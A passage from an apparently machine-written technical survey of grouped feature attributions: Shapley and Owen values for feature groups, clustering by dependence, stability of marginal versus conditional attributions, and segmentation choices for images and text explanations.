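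Some researchers divide a group's importance by its number of features, so that large groups don't score highly just because of their size. Au and colleagues give an example where this reverses the ranking. One group has six features, two of which affect the outcome, and another has two features, one of which affects it. All three useful features have the same coefficient, so the larger group is about twice as important. Dividing by size gives the larger group 2/6 and the smaller group 1/2, which ranks the smaller one first. They recommend checking the Shapley values of the individual features instead, which the analyst can also use to find features that could be removed from the group.

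### The costs of grouping

The most obvious drawback is lost detail. Jullum and colleagues attribute the single mother's high insurance risk to her long commute and the two children who drive, but this can't be confirmed from the value for personal information, because the group also contains her income, education and job, any of which could have contributed. An insurer that had to give her specific reasons would need to examine the individual features. Jullum and colleagues see the loss of detail as a strength in most situations, because it makes people focus on the bigger picture. They also suggest leaving a few features of special interest ungrouped.

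Grouping can also hide opposite effects that cancel. Suppose the two young drivers raise the mother's predicted probability by ten percentage points and her income lowers it by ten. Personal information would then receive an attribution of about zero, the same as for a customer with average personal details. Owen values could show the two effects separately.

Cancellation is useful, however, when the opposite attributions come from the way a model combines redundant columns. In the earlier example, two identical features had attributions of 2 and −1, and the group's value of 1 better describes how the model behaves on real cases.

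Correlation between groups brings back the problems that grouping is meant to solve. If obesity and sleep apnoea are in separate groups, for example, their marginal and conditional attributions still differ. Attributions also depend on how the features are grouped. Suppose three features are identical and the prediction is 1 above the average. If the features are explained separately, each receives a conditional attribution of 1/3. If an analyst groups the first two, the third receives 1/2.

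Analysts can reduce the correlation between groups by clustering features that depend on each other. Jullum and colleagues prefer to group features by meaning, because they find clusters based on dependence hard to interpret. But features with different meanings are often correlated. In the insurance data, for example, a customer's income and the value of the car are in different groups. If richer customers tend to own more expensive cars, the analyst still has to decide whether to use income when filling in the car's value.

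## Can groups be found from the data when none are given?

Users have to supply the list of groups to compute group Shapley values with *shapr*. The insurance features had meanings that suggested groups, but a table of hundreds of similar measurements may suggest none. In that case, an analyst can use a clustering algorithm to group features that depend strongly on each other.

The usual algorithms start with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups until only one remains. The merges form a tree with the features as its leaves, and cutting the tree at some height gives a partition. The analyst has to choose the height of the cut, a measure of dependence to determine how dissimilar two features are, and a linkage, which is the rule for how dissimilar two groups are. Single linkage uses the dissimilarity of the most similar pair of features with one from each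 group, complete linkage uses that of the least similar pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs.

### Twelve groups from 28 mortgage features

For the bank's mortgage data, Aas and colleagues measured dependence with Kendall's τ. Take any two customers and check whether the one with the higher value of feature j also has the higher value of feature k. Across all pairs of customers, τ is the share of pairs in which the two orders agree minus the share in which they disagree:

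τ = Σ sign(x_ij − x_lj) · sign(x_ik − x_lk) / [n(n − 1)]

where i and l run over all ordered pairs of different records and n is the number of records. If the orders agree for 90 per cent of pairs and disagree for 10 per cent, τ is 0.8. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient reaches 1 only if the points lie on a straight line, but τ is 1 for any relationship that always rises.

Aas and colleagues defined the dissimilarity of two features as 1 − |τ|, so features that move in opposite directions also count as similar. They used complete linkage, so every two features in a group are at least as similar as the cut requires. To choose the cut, they minimised the Kelley-Gardner-Sutcliffe penalty, which is the average dissimilarity within groups plus a term that grows with the number of groups. They set the weight of this term to 0.1 instead of the software's default of 1, and obtained 12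 groups. One group contained the average, maximum and variability of a customer's daily number of transactions, and another contained a single feature. They clustered the features once for all customers, because groups that differed between customers would make the explanations hard to compare.

Summing the Shapley values within each group did not remove the disagreement between marginal and conditional attributions. For the two customers that Aas and colleagues present, KernelSHAP and their conditional method ranked the 12 groups very differently. The exact totals would have agreed if the groups had been independent and the model had been a sum of separate functions of each group. Clustering guarantees neither condition. It puts the most strongly dependent features together but can leave considerable dependence between groups, and boosted trees can combine features from different groups.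 Aas and colleagues call their choices of dependence measure and clustering method "not canonical in any sense".

### Why dependence makes marginal attributions unstable

Miroshnikov and colleagues give a mathematical reason for grouping features by dependence. They examine how much attributions can change when the model changes slightly. They measure the distance between two models, f and g, by the typical difference between their predictions on real data:

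distance = √E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ]

The distance between two sets of attributions is measured in the same way as the distance between two models. An attribution method is stable if the attributions for two models never differ by more than some fixed multiple of the distance between the models.

Conditional Shapley values are stable. If the predictions of two models typically differ by some amount, such as 0.1, their conditional attributions for any feature typically differ by no more than that amount. This holds because the conditional value function averages the model's output over real cases, and averaging cannot increase the typical size of a difference.

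The marginal value function also averages over spliced records. If some splices are impossible, models that agree on all real data can have different attributions, as x1 and 2·x1 − x2 did when the two features were identical. If the splices are possible but very rare, models that agree on all real data have the same attributions, but a tiny difference between models can still cause a very large difference in their attributions.

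An example from Miroshnikov and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Suppose x1 and x2 are two readings of a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.01. The model is 10·(x1 − x2). The readings nearly cancel, so the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.14 and are almost the same as those of a model that always returns zero. But the marginal attributions are 10·x1 and −10·x2, which are typically about 10 in size, while the zero model's are 0. If the factor 10 is replaced by 1/√δ, where δ is the standard deviation of the errors, the predictions approach zero and the attributions grow without limit as δ approaches zero.

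If x1 and x2 form one group, its attribution is the whole prediction, which is typically about 0.14. When groups are independent, their marginal and conditional attributions are equal, so the marginal ones are as stable as the conditional ones. This is approximately true when the groups are only weakly dependent.

The guarantee covers each group's total but not how that total is divided among the group's features. Computing marginal Owen values still mixes feature values from different records within a group, so the Owen values can remain unstable. Even when the groups are independent, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove stability only for a feature that is alone in its group or whose group consists of independent features.

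### Detecting curved relationships

Independence rules out every kind of relationship, including those that rise and then fall, which τ can miss. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore use the maximal information coefficient (MIC). Imagine drawing a grid over a scatter plot of two features. The mutual information, I, measures how much a point's column reveals about its row. MIC is the highest value, over all possible grids, of

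I / log(the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller)

The maximal information coefficient (MIC) between two features lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if they are independent. Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster features hierarchically with average linkage, using 1 − MIC as the dissimilarity.

One simulation compared the maximal information coefficient (MIC) with Pearson correlation for grouping seven features. The first feature was uniformly distributed, and the next three were noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. The fifth was unrelated to the others, and the last two were the coordinates of points near a circle. With a cutoff of 0.7, MIC recovered these three groups exactly. Pearson correlation only paired the first feature with the noisy version of half its value and left the other five ungrouped.

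However, both measures compare only two features at a time, while the stability theorem requires whole groups to be independent. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x3 = x1·x2. Any two of these features are independent, so MIC is 0 for every pair and clustering would not group any of them. Yet any two determine the third, and a record that combines x1 and x2 from one case with x3 from another is impossible half the time.

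### Instability in trained models

Miroshnikov and colleagues also looked for instability in models trained in the ordinary way. They simulated an outcome equal to 3·x2·x3 plus noise, where x1 nearly duplicated x2 but had no effect, and x3 was independent of both. They trained boosted trees on five versions of the data, with different amounts of noise in x1 and x2. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between each model and the true formula on the same test records. For comparison, the typical size of the true formula's output is 1.37.

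| Noise in x1 and x2 | Predictions | Marginal attribution of x1 | Marginal attribution of x1 and x2 as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.027 |

All five models predicted about equally well. The model trained without noise used x1 and x2 about equally, so its attribution for x1 was far from the correct value of zero. The model trained with the most noise did not use x1, which does not appear in the true formula. The group's attribution was close to correct in every model.

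The effect was weaker in data on credit card customers. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two kinds of boosted trees on 20 features to predict who would default on a payment. They cut the clustering tree at four heights:

| Height of the cut | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 15 |
| 0.49 | 12 |
| 0.62 | 10 |
| 0.77 | 6 |

At every cut, the two models' group attributions differed less in total than their attributions for single features. This difference shrank to about the size of the difference between the models' predictions only with six groups, which gave the most stable but least detailed explanation.

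Grouping the features also revealed dilution. With 12 groups, the amounts of a customer's last six bills formed one group. Credit limit ranked above each of the six amounts but below the group as a whole.

### A chain with no natural groups

In some data, no cut produces nearly independent groups. Suppose ten jointly normal features form a chain, such as measurements taken at ten successive times, and the correlation between features i and j is 0.9^|i − j|. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, features three steps apart have a correlation of 0.73, and the two ends have a correlation of 0.39. With 1 minus the correlation as the dissimilarity, the linkage largely determines the groups:

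| Linkage | Possible result of a cut at 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Single | All ten features in one group |
| Average | Features 1–4 and 5–10 |
| Complete | Features 1–4, 5–8 and 9–10 |

Single linkage joins all ten features at a dissimilarity of 0.1 because each one is close to its neighbour. The attribution of this group is the prediction minus the average prediction, which is perfectly stable but doesn't show which features contributed to the prediction.

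Complete linkage allows at most four features per group, because features four steps apart have a dissimilarity of 0.34, which exceeds the cutoff. Each boundary separates two neighbours with a correlation of 0.9, while the first and last features in a group of four have a correlation of only 0.73. The boundaries are arbitrary because all nine pairs of neighbours are equally similar, so the groups could also be 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10. The result depends on how the software breaks ties or, in a real sample, on random variation.

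The boundaries between groups affect the explanation. Suppose the features average zero, and compare the models x4 and 2·x4 − x5 for a record in which every feature equals 1. Both models predict 1. If a boundary separates features 4 and 5, the marginal attributions of their groups are 1 and 0 for the model x4, and 2 and −1 for the model 2·x4 − x5. If the two features are in the same group, that group receives 1 under both models.

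Grouping also does not settle the choice between marginal and conditional attributions. For the model x5 and the same record, the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9–10 receive marginal attributions of 0, 1 and 0, but conditional attributions of about 0.35, 0.41 and 0.23.

The groups that a given cut produces also depend on the dependence measure. For jointly normal features, correlations of 0.9 and 0.81 correspond to τ values of 0.71 and 0.60. With 1 − |τ| as the dissimilarity, neighbours are 0.29 apart and features two steps apart are 0.40 apart. Complete linkage with a cut at 0.3 would allow at most two features per group instead of four.

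Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. Doing this for the chain would show which conclusions depend on an arbitrary boundary.

Published tests tend to vary only one of the choices. Miroshnikov and colleagues varied the cut, while *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) varies the dependence measure. Its method explains models of multivariate time series and groups the variables using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear dependence. The paper's test deletes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's error rises. On four datasets, HSIC scored better than Pearson correlation, random groups and no groups. There were as many random groups as HSIC groups, so HSIC's advantage over them did not come from the number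 of groups. But the test measures how well explanations identify influential inputs, not whether the attributions would be similar under another reasonable grouping.

### The tree in the SHAP library

An analyst can avoid choosing a cut by using the whole tree. The partition explainer in the SHAP library does this by computing Owen values recursively. It divides the credit between the two main branches of the tree, then divides each branch's credit between its two sub-branches, and continues down to single features. The library builds the tree from correlations by default, but users can supply their own, as in SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*.

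This greatly reduces the number of coalitions. A balanced tree with 64 features has six levels. At each level on the path from the top to a given feature, there is one neighbouring branch, whose features are either all known or all absent. That leaves 2^6 = 64 combinations per feature, or about 4,000 for all the features, instead of 2^64 coalitions. In a balanced tree, the total therefore grows with the square of the number of features, but clustering does not guarantee a balanced tree. If every merge adds a single feature to one growing group, as can happen with single linkage, the tree has 63 levels and the total grows exponentially again.

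The partition explainer takes values for absent features from background records, so its attributions are marginal. The library's documentation says that correlations are "accounted for" in the limited sense that a tightly dependent group's total credit does not depend on how the model behaves when the correlations within that group are broken. But the explainer still mixes values from different records within the group to divide that total among its features, so two identical features in the model 2·x1 − x2 again receive 2 and −1.

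Correlations between branches can also cause extrapolation. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that, in trees of this kind, if the groups at some height are independent, marginal and conditional attributions agree for every group above that height. In the chain of ten features, the only group this result covers is the one that contains every feature.

If the user limits the number of model runs, the explainer may stop before it reaches single features and divide a group's credit among its members. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, this works well for text and images but can be undesirable for tables. Two other explainers in the library can use the same tree without stopping at groups. With no limit on model runs, all three give the same answer.

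The choice of tree can matter as much as the formula. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue that the quality of Owen values depends heavily on how the tree groups the features. The SHAP library's standard tree for images divides them into rectangles, which can cut through objects. They instead merge regions using weights that take the model's attributions into account, and report more accurate explanations on five image datasets and one tabular dataset.

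### Grouping by what the model combines

Clustering by dependence ignores the model, but *Shapley Sets* groups features according to whether the value function can separate them. Two sets of features, A and B, interact if knowing B changes the effect of learning A:

v(A ∪ B) − v(B) ≠ v(A) − v(∅)

Checking every possible pair of sets would take too long, so the algorithm searches by halves:

1. Start a group with one feature and test whether it interacts with all the remaining features taken together.
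2. If it does, split the remaining features into two halves and test each half. Keep splitting the halves that interact until only single features are left, and add these to the group.
3. Test the larger group against the remaining features, because its new members may interact with others.
4. When the group stops growing, start a new one with the next feature.

For n features, the running time grows in proportion to n log n. Since the finished groups do not interact, the order in which they become known does not affect their attributions, and each group's attribution is v(group) − v(∅), without the Shapley sum. With a conditional value function, however, each test still requires an estimate of the absent features' distribution. *Shapley Sets* estimates this distribution by assuming that the features are jointly normal.

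Groups based on the model can differ completely from groups based on the data. The table compares clustering by dependence with *Shapley Sets* for two models, using a marginal value function:

| Model | Features | Groups from the data | Groups from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2·x2·x3 | All independent | Each feature alone | x1 alone, x2 with x3 |
| x1 + x3 | x2 is a copy of x3, x1 is independent | x1 alone, x2 with x3 | Each feature alone |

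In the first model, if each feature has an average of 0 and a value of 1 in the input being explained, the prediction is 3 and the average prediction is 0. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1, whereas *Shapley Sets* gives 1 to x1 and 2 to the pair x2 and x3. The paper argues that the equal Shapley values are misleading because a small change in x2 or x3 has twice the effect of the same change in x1.

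With a conditional value function, *Shapley Sets* would group x2 with x3 in the second model, because once one is known, the other adds nothing. The conditional version therefore groups features that are dependent in the data as well as features that the model combines. If x1 were proportional to x2 in the first model, the conditional version would put all three features in one group.

The paper's tests favour its own method because they treat the value of a feature's whole group as the correct answer for that feature. Any method that divides this value among the group's members is bound to score badly. On three formulas with seven independent features, *Shapley Sets* had an average error of zero, while ordinary Shapley values had errors between 0.34 and 1.14.

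In a more informative test, the researchers trained boosted trees on data from a linear formula, then added an exact copy of one feature and trained a new model. The average error of conditional Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150 because some of the credit for the other features shifted to the copy. The error of *Shapley Sets* rose only from 0.071 to 0.074 because the copy was grouped with the feature it duplicated.

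On real data, nobody knows the correct groups, and the result depends on a threshold for how large an interaction must be to count. The researchers found that the conditional version's groups varied a lot when they set this threshold by the usual rule. They also acknowledge that the method can't usefully explain a model such as x1·x2·x3, because it puts all the features in one group. Many neural networks and large tree ensembles combine most of their features to some degree. For these models, a low threshold can put nearly everything in one group. A high threshold ignores real interactions, so the attributions no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

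## What counts as a feature in images, text and signals?

A single pixel rarely means anything on its own, unlike most columns in a table. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 pixels, and a reader learns little from being told that one of them contributed 0.002 to the label "dog". The same is true of one instant of a heart recording and of a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model takes as its smallest unit of text.

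When a classifier recognises a dog in a photo, the credit is spread across thousands of pixels, so the attribution for each one tends to be tiny. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the classifier can still recognise the dog with one pixel greyed out. A conditional attribution instead fills in the pixel from its neighbours, which changes the output even less.

Images and text usually have no established groups of features comparable to gene sets. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) point out that experts often know which groups matter but find them hard to define formally, and that marking them by hand is expensive.

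Analysts therefore use ready-made units. For images, these are often superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels with similar colours. The SLIC algorithm describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and clusters the pixels around a chosen number of centres. Quickshift, which many LIME users use, links each pixel to similar pixels nearby. Analysts can also use a regular grid or the segments produced by a neural network trained to outline objects. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) builds a hierarchy of such segments for LIME. For text, the units are words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs, and for signals they are windows of time. All these units come from the input alone, without running the model being explained.

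### How much the segmentation changes an explanation

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how this choice affects LIME. They trained a neural network to sort scanned documents into 16 categories and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with regular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

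| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

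Agreement is the average rank correlation between explanations of the same scan that differ only in LIME's random masks. The insertion score is high if the model's confidence rises quickly as a masked page is revealed region by region, starting with the highest-ranked. The deletion score is low if confidence falls quickly as regions are masked in the same order.

With Quickshift, two runs on the same scan often ranked the regions quite differently. This is partly because LIME estimates a coefficient for each region, so it needs more masked copies when there are more regions. The most stable segmentation was the 4 × 4 grid, which has only 16 regions and ignores the layout of the page, so stability doesn't show that the regions are meaningful. The insertion score is also hard to compare across segmentations. It fell from 0.764 to 0.179 when the rest of the page became one extra region, although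 the text boxes stayed the same.

The segmentation can also hide what a model relies on. Many of these scans carry identification codes that are specific to a category, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers used the codes as a shortcut and lost accuracy when the codes were covered. In a sample of 60 scans, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the background around it. The comparison covers only scans where the text boxes had put the code first, so it doesn't measure how often SLIC finds a code that the text boxes miss.

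The effect also occurs in images. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) found that the regions LIME marked as relevant in biological images varied strongly with the superpixel algorithm. Of the four algorithms they tried, Quickshift gave the poorest match to the regions people had marked.

On photographs, the segmentation can matter more than the attribution formula. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and formula on three image classifiers. Its score compares how quickly a prediction weakens when the highest-ranked pixels are covered first and when the lowest-ranked are covered first. With a grid, the average scores of four formulas, including LIME and KernelSHAP, ranged only from 14.6 to 15.8 per cent. Switching to SLIC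 with the same number of segments raised each average by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The number of masked copies had a larger effect. With random masks, LIME's score rose from 6.8 per cent with 50 copies to 25.8 per cent with several thousand.

SLIC was better than a grid on photographs. On the scanned documents, the 4 × 4 grid had a much better insertion score than SLIC and a slightly worse deletion score, so a segmentation that works for one kind of image may not suit another.

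### Splitting a region only where it matters

Large regions are cheap to explain but show little detail. Hierarchical methods start with large regions and split only the important ones. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, introduced one called h-Shap:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants and compute their Shapley values. This takes 16 model runs, one for each coalition of quadrants.
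2. Drop every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold.
3. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, until the regions reach a chosen minimum size.

If k of the n smallest regions are relevant, h-Shap takes at most 16 · k · log₄(n) model runs. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 1,024 regions of 32 by 32 pixels, which h-Shap reaches in five rounds. If three of these regions are relevant, it takes at most 16 × 3 × 5 = 240 runs, whereas computing exact Shapley values for all the regions would require evaluating 2^1024 coalitions.

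The h-Shap result equals the exact Shapley values if the model's output is 1 whenever at least one relevant region is visible and 0 otherwise. A model that detects infected cells in a blood smear comes close to this, because one infected cell is enough for a positive result. Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on simulated images of coloured shapes, blood smears from malaria patients, and street scenes with traffic lights. It located the relevant objects more accurately than other Shapley-based methods and was 10 to 100 times faster.

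h-Shap can fail when parts of an image affect the output only in combination. Suppose a classifier reports a bicycle only if the image has one wheel in the upper-left quadrant and another in the lower-right. In the first round, each of these quadrants gets a Shapley value of ½. But when h-Shap splits the upper-left quadrant, it masks the rest of the image, including the other wheel. No part of the quadrant can then change the output, so the search ends without locating either wheel. h-Shap can also miss a quadrant whose evidence for and against a label cancels out, because that quadrant gets zero in the first round and is never split.

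Features can also be too small. In the malaria images, the explanation failed at 5 by 5 pixels because the model couldn't recognise a cell from such a small piece. Quadrant borders can also cut through an object. Teneggi and colleagues suggest averaging the results over shifted grids or using borders that follow the image.

*ShapBPT* takes the second approach. It builds a tree by repeatedly merging adjacent regions that look alike, then works down from the top, always splitting the region with the largest total attribution. Each split takes two model runs, so the user can limit the number of runs in advance.

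### From paragraphs to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) applies the same idea to text. Its framework, MExGen, explains why a language model wrote a particular summary or answer. To do this, it first converts the output text into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original output given the altered input. Otherwise, it measures how similar the new output is to the original.

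MExGen first computes attributions for large units such as sentences. The user or an automatic rule then picks a few important sentences to divide into phrases or words, while the others remain whole. Suppose a document has 40 sentences of 20 words each, and the attribution method needs ten model runs per unit. Explaining all 800 words at once would take 8,000 runs. Dividing only three sentences into words would take 1,370 runs in total, with 400 for the original 40 sentences and 970 for the resulting 37 sentences and 60 words.

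MExGen uses simplified attribution methods to keep the amount of computation proportional to the number of units. One computes Shapley values from coalitions of nearby units only. Another is a version of LIME that changes a few units at a time. In tests on summarisation and question answering, these methods identified the influential parts of the input more often than standard LIME and the SHAP library's partition explainer, which were allowed at least as many model runs.

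Redundancy is a problem here, as it is with correlated columns. If two distant sentences state the same fact, removing either one may leave the summary unchanged. A method that removes sentences together only when they are near each other never removes both at once, so it gives each little credit, and the user might not examine either one more closely.

Researchers disagree about the best unit for language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) favours sentences because people can relate them to concepts. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, favour tokens because users often want to check one number, year or name in an answer, and a sentence is too coarse for that. Even with efficient estimators such as SPEX and ProxySPEX, the user still has to choose the units.

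The better unit can also depend on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier parts of a conversation influenced a later one, and compares words with sentences in 20 conversations using Llama 3.1 8B. Sentences worked better for a method based on the model's attention weights, because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens, and averaging over a sentence smooths this out. Words worked better for another method, AttnTrace, and raised the share of true sources it found by 0.28 on one of two benchmarks. But words required far more model runs, so the paper uses sentences by default.

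Two analysts who both use sentences as features can still get different results, because there is more than one way to score a sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) computes attributions for tokens and averages them within each sentence, but notes that some methods can remove whole sentences instead. Averaging can hide a single decisive word. If one word in a 20-word sentence has an attribution of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.05. A five-word sentence in which every word has 0.1 would rank higher, even though its total is half as large.

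### Why single features fall short

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanations that score features individually have a limit no method can remove. For example, a model might multiply d features, each either 0 or 1, so that its output is 1 when all of them are 1. An explanation of that output gives each feature a number α_i, and the numbers for any set of features should add up to the drop in output when the whole set is changed to zero.

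Removing any single feature lowers the output by 1, so every α_i should be 1. But removing two features together also lowers it by only 1, so α_1 + α_2 should be 1. These requirements conflict, and with two features the three errors |1 − α_1|, |1 − α_2| and |1 − α_1 − α_2| always add up to at least 1.

For more features, You and colleagues express the smallest possible total error over all subsets of features as the solution of a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints). Any valid solution of the program's dual problem gives a lower bound on this error, which holds for every possible set of attributions, including Shapley values. They prove a similar bound for adding features to an empty input when the model is a sum of two products that share some features. They computed the bounds for up to 20 features and conjecture that the total error grows exponentially.

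The growth is less severe than it sounds because the number of subsets also doubles with every feature. If each of the d features gets 2/d, the error for removing k of them is |1 − 2k/d|, which is small for the many subsets that contain about half the features. The average error per subset is about 0.18 with 20 features, while with two features it can't be lower than 0.25. But the error for removing one of the 20 features is 0.9, and readers of the explanation are most likely to have that case in mind.

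Groups avoid the contradiction. If all the features in the product form one group with a contribution of 1, and the group counts as removed once any member is missing, every prediction is correct. A sum of two products needs two groups, which overlap if the products share features. You and colleagues prove that a polynomial that combines m different sets of features never needs more than m groups. They describe the features within a product as correlated, but the proof concerns features that the model combines, which may be independent in the data. Even with zero error, a single group containing every pixel doesn't show where the evidence is.

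### Learning the groups

The network that You and colleagues propose, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns its groups during training. It has three components:

- A group generator scores the parts of the input, such as square patches of a photograph, and forms up to 20 groups. Each contains the 20 per cent of parts with the highest scores for that group.
- The original model, which stays unchanged, makes a prediction from each group with the rest of the input blacked out.
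- A group selector gives each group a weight, often zero. The final prediction is the weighted sum of the groups' predictions.

Weiqiu You and colleagues trained the generator and selector using only the correct outputs, with no examples of good groups. The prediction is the sum of the groups' contributions, so the explanation is exact. But the original model has to extrapolate, because it makes predictions from mostly black images. The researchers reply that modern transformers, the type of network they used for photographs and text, tolerate missing patches well.

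Researchers tested Sum-of-Parts on photographs, reading comprehension, and simulated maps of the mass in the universe. For comparison, they ran the original models on only the 20 per cent of each input that SHAP or LIME ranked highest.

| Method | Photographs (error rate) | Mass maps (mean squared error) | Reading (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full input | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
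| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| Top 20 per cent by SHAP | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |
| Top 20 per cent by LIME | 0.327 | 0.049 | 0.475 |

Sum-of-Parts was the most accurate of these explainable versions, but it could use up to 20 groups, while SHAP and LIME each supplied one. It also made nearly three times as many errors on photographs as the original model. Its explanations are exact for the new network but not for the original model, which someone may have wanted to explain.

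The generator could in principle encode the answer in the shapes of its groups, which would make the selector's weights meaningless. To check, You et al. trained other models to guess a photograph's label from the shapes alone. A convolutional network was right 0.1 per cent of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 labels. A linear model reached 2.6 per cent, so the shapes contain a little information about the label.

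The groups overlapped with the labelled objects in photographs more than those of any other method tested, scoring 0.63 against 0.51 for the next best. A test with people was inconclusive. Participants saw the groups for four possible labels and guessed which label the model had chosen, but the differences between most methods were within the margin of error.

### Comparing groups with those of experts

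The FIX benchmark tests whether automatically found groups of features match the ones experts use. Jin and colleagues worked with specialists on six datasets from medicine, cosmology and psychology. Each feature's score is the average quality of the groups that contain it, or zero if it is in no group, and the benchmark averages these scores over all features. In the medical images, a group's quality is its largest overlap with any marked anatomical structure, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For the other datasets, the specialists helped design the quality formulas.

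| Groups | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays | Mass maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Quickshift | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Segment Anything | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Scores can't be compared between columns, because each dataset has its own measure or annotations. On the surgery images, Segment Anything, a large neural network that outlines objects, did no better than treating the whole image as one group, and neither did any other method. A single group is useless as an explanation, but it scores well because its overlap with the largest marked structure is the share of the image that this structure covers. On the mass maps, even random groups scored about as well as the others, so the measure can hardly distinguish good groups from bad ones.

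For simulated observations of supernovae and other changing objects in the sky, fixed windows of time scored at most 0.06, while clusters of similar windows scored 0.26. In text labelled for politeness, single words scored 0.69, phrases 0.64 and sentences 0.61. This ranking follows from the formula, which averages the similarity of a group's words to each list of polite or rude expressions and keeps the highest average. Each word can match a different list, so dividing a sentence into words can never lower the score. The ranking therefore doesn't show that experts would prefer single words.

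### What learned groups describe

The groups in Sum-of-Parts depend on the original model, the data and the training objective, whose effects are hard to separate. The generator starts from the model's internal representation of the input, but training rewards groups that predict the correct output. Under the 20 per cent rule, an object that fills 5 per cent of a photograph has to share its group with other patches, and one that fills 60 per cent can't fit into a single group. You et al. also blurred the scores of neighbouring parts in photographs and text to make the groups more connected, so the tidy shapes in the photographs are partly a result of the blurring. They left this step out for the mass maps, where they saw no reason to prefer connected regions.

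Because images contain redundant information, many different fifths of a photograph may be enough to recognise a beagle, and the labels don't determine which of them the generator should choose. Training the generator several times from different random starting points and comparing the resulting groups would show how much the choice varies.

The mass maps provide some evidence that the groups can reflect more than the training settings. In predictions of the universe's matter density, groups corresponding to voids (large regions with little matter) contributed 51 per cent on average, and groups corresponding to dense clusters contributed 34 per cent. Earlier research using other explanation methods also found that voids were the most important structures in maps with little noise.

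Agreeing with experts is a different goal from describing the model. Jin and colleagues give the example of the word "puppy", which may be more common in joyful comments but does not itself express an emotion. A classifier might still rely on it, as the document classifiers relied on identification codes. A group of features that exposed such a shortcut would help someone check the model, but it would tend to score poorly on a benchmark based on the features experts consider relevant.

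## How can one tell whether an attribution is correct?

An analyst can check a prediction against what later happened, but no dataset lists the correct attributions. Knowing the model and the data distribution completely isn't enough to determine them either. In the earlier example with f = x2 and a correlation of 0.9, both are fully known, yet the record (1, 1) has marginal attributions of 0 and 1 and conditional attributions of 0.45 and 0.55.

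A simulation has a correct answer only after the researcher has chosen a value function. This is why marginal attributions did better in Janzing and colleagues' simulation and conditional ones did better in Aas and colleagues' simulations.

Some tests check only part of what makes an attribution correct. Sarpong and Commey describe one that replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, failed this test. Marginal and conditional attributions both depend on the model's outputs, so the test can't show which is correct. In another test, researchers plant a shortcut in the training texts, such as a word that always accompanies one label. They confirm that the model uses the word and then check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. The researchers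 then know the right answer for one decisive feature, but not how several correlated features should share credit.

### Deleting and inserting features

The most common tests are deletion and insertion, which Telnoff and colleagues used on scanned documents. Deletion removes features in order of importance, insertion adds them in that order, and both record how quickly the output changes. Both tests need values for the absent features, which is also a problem for the attributions themselves. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change only because the model never saw such inputs during training.

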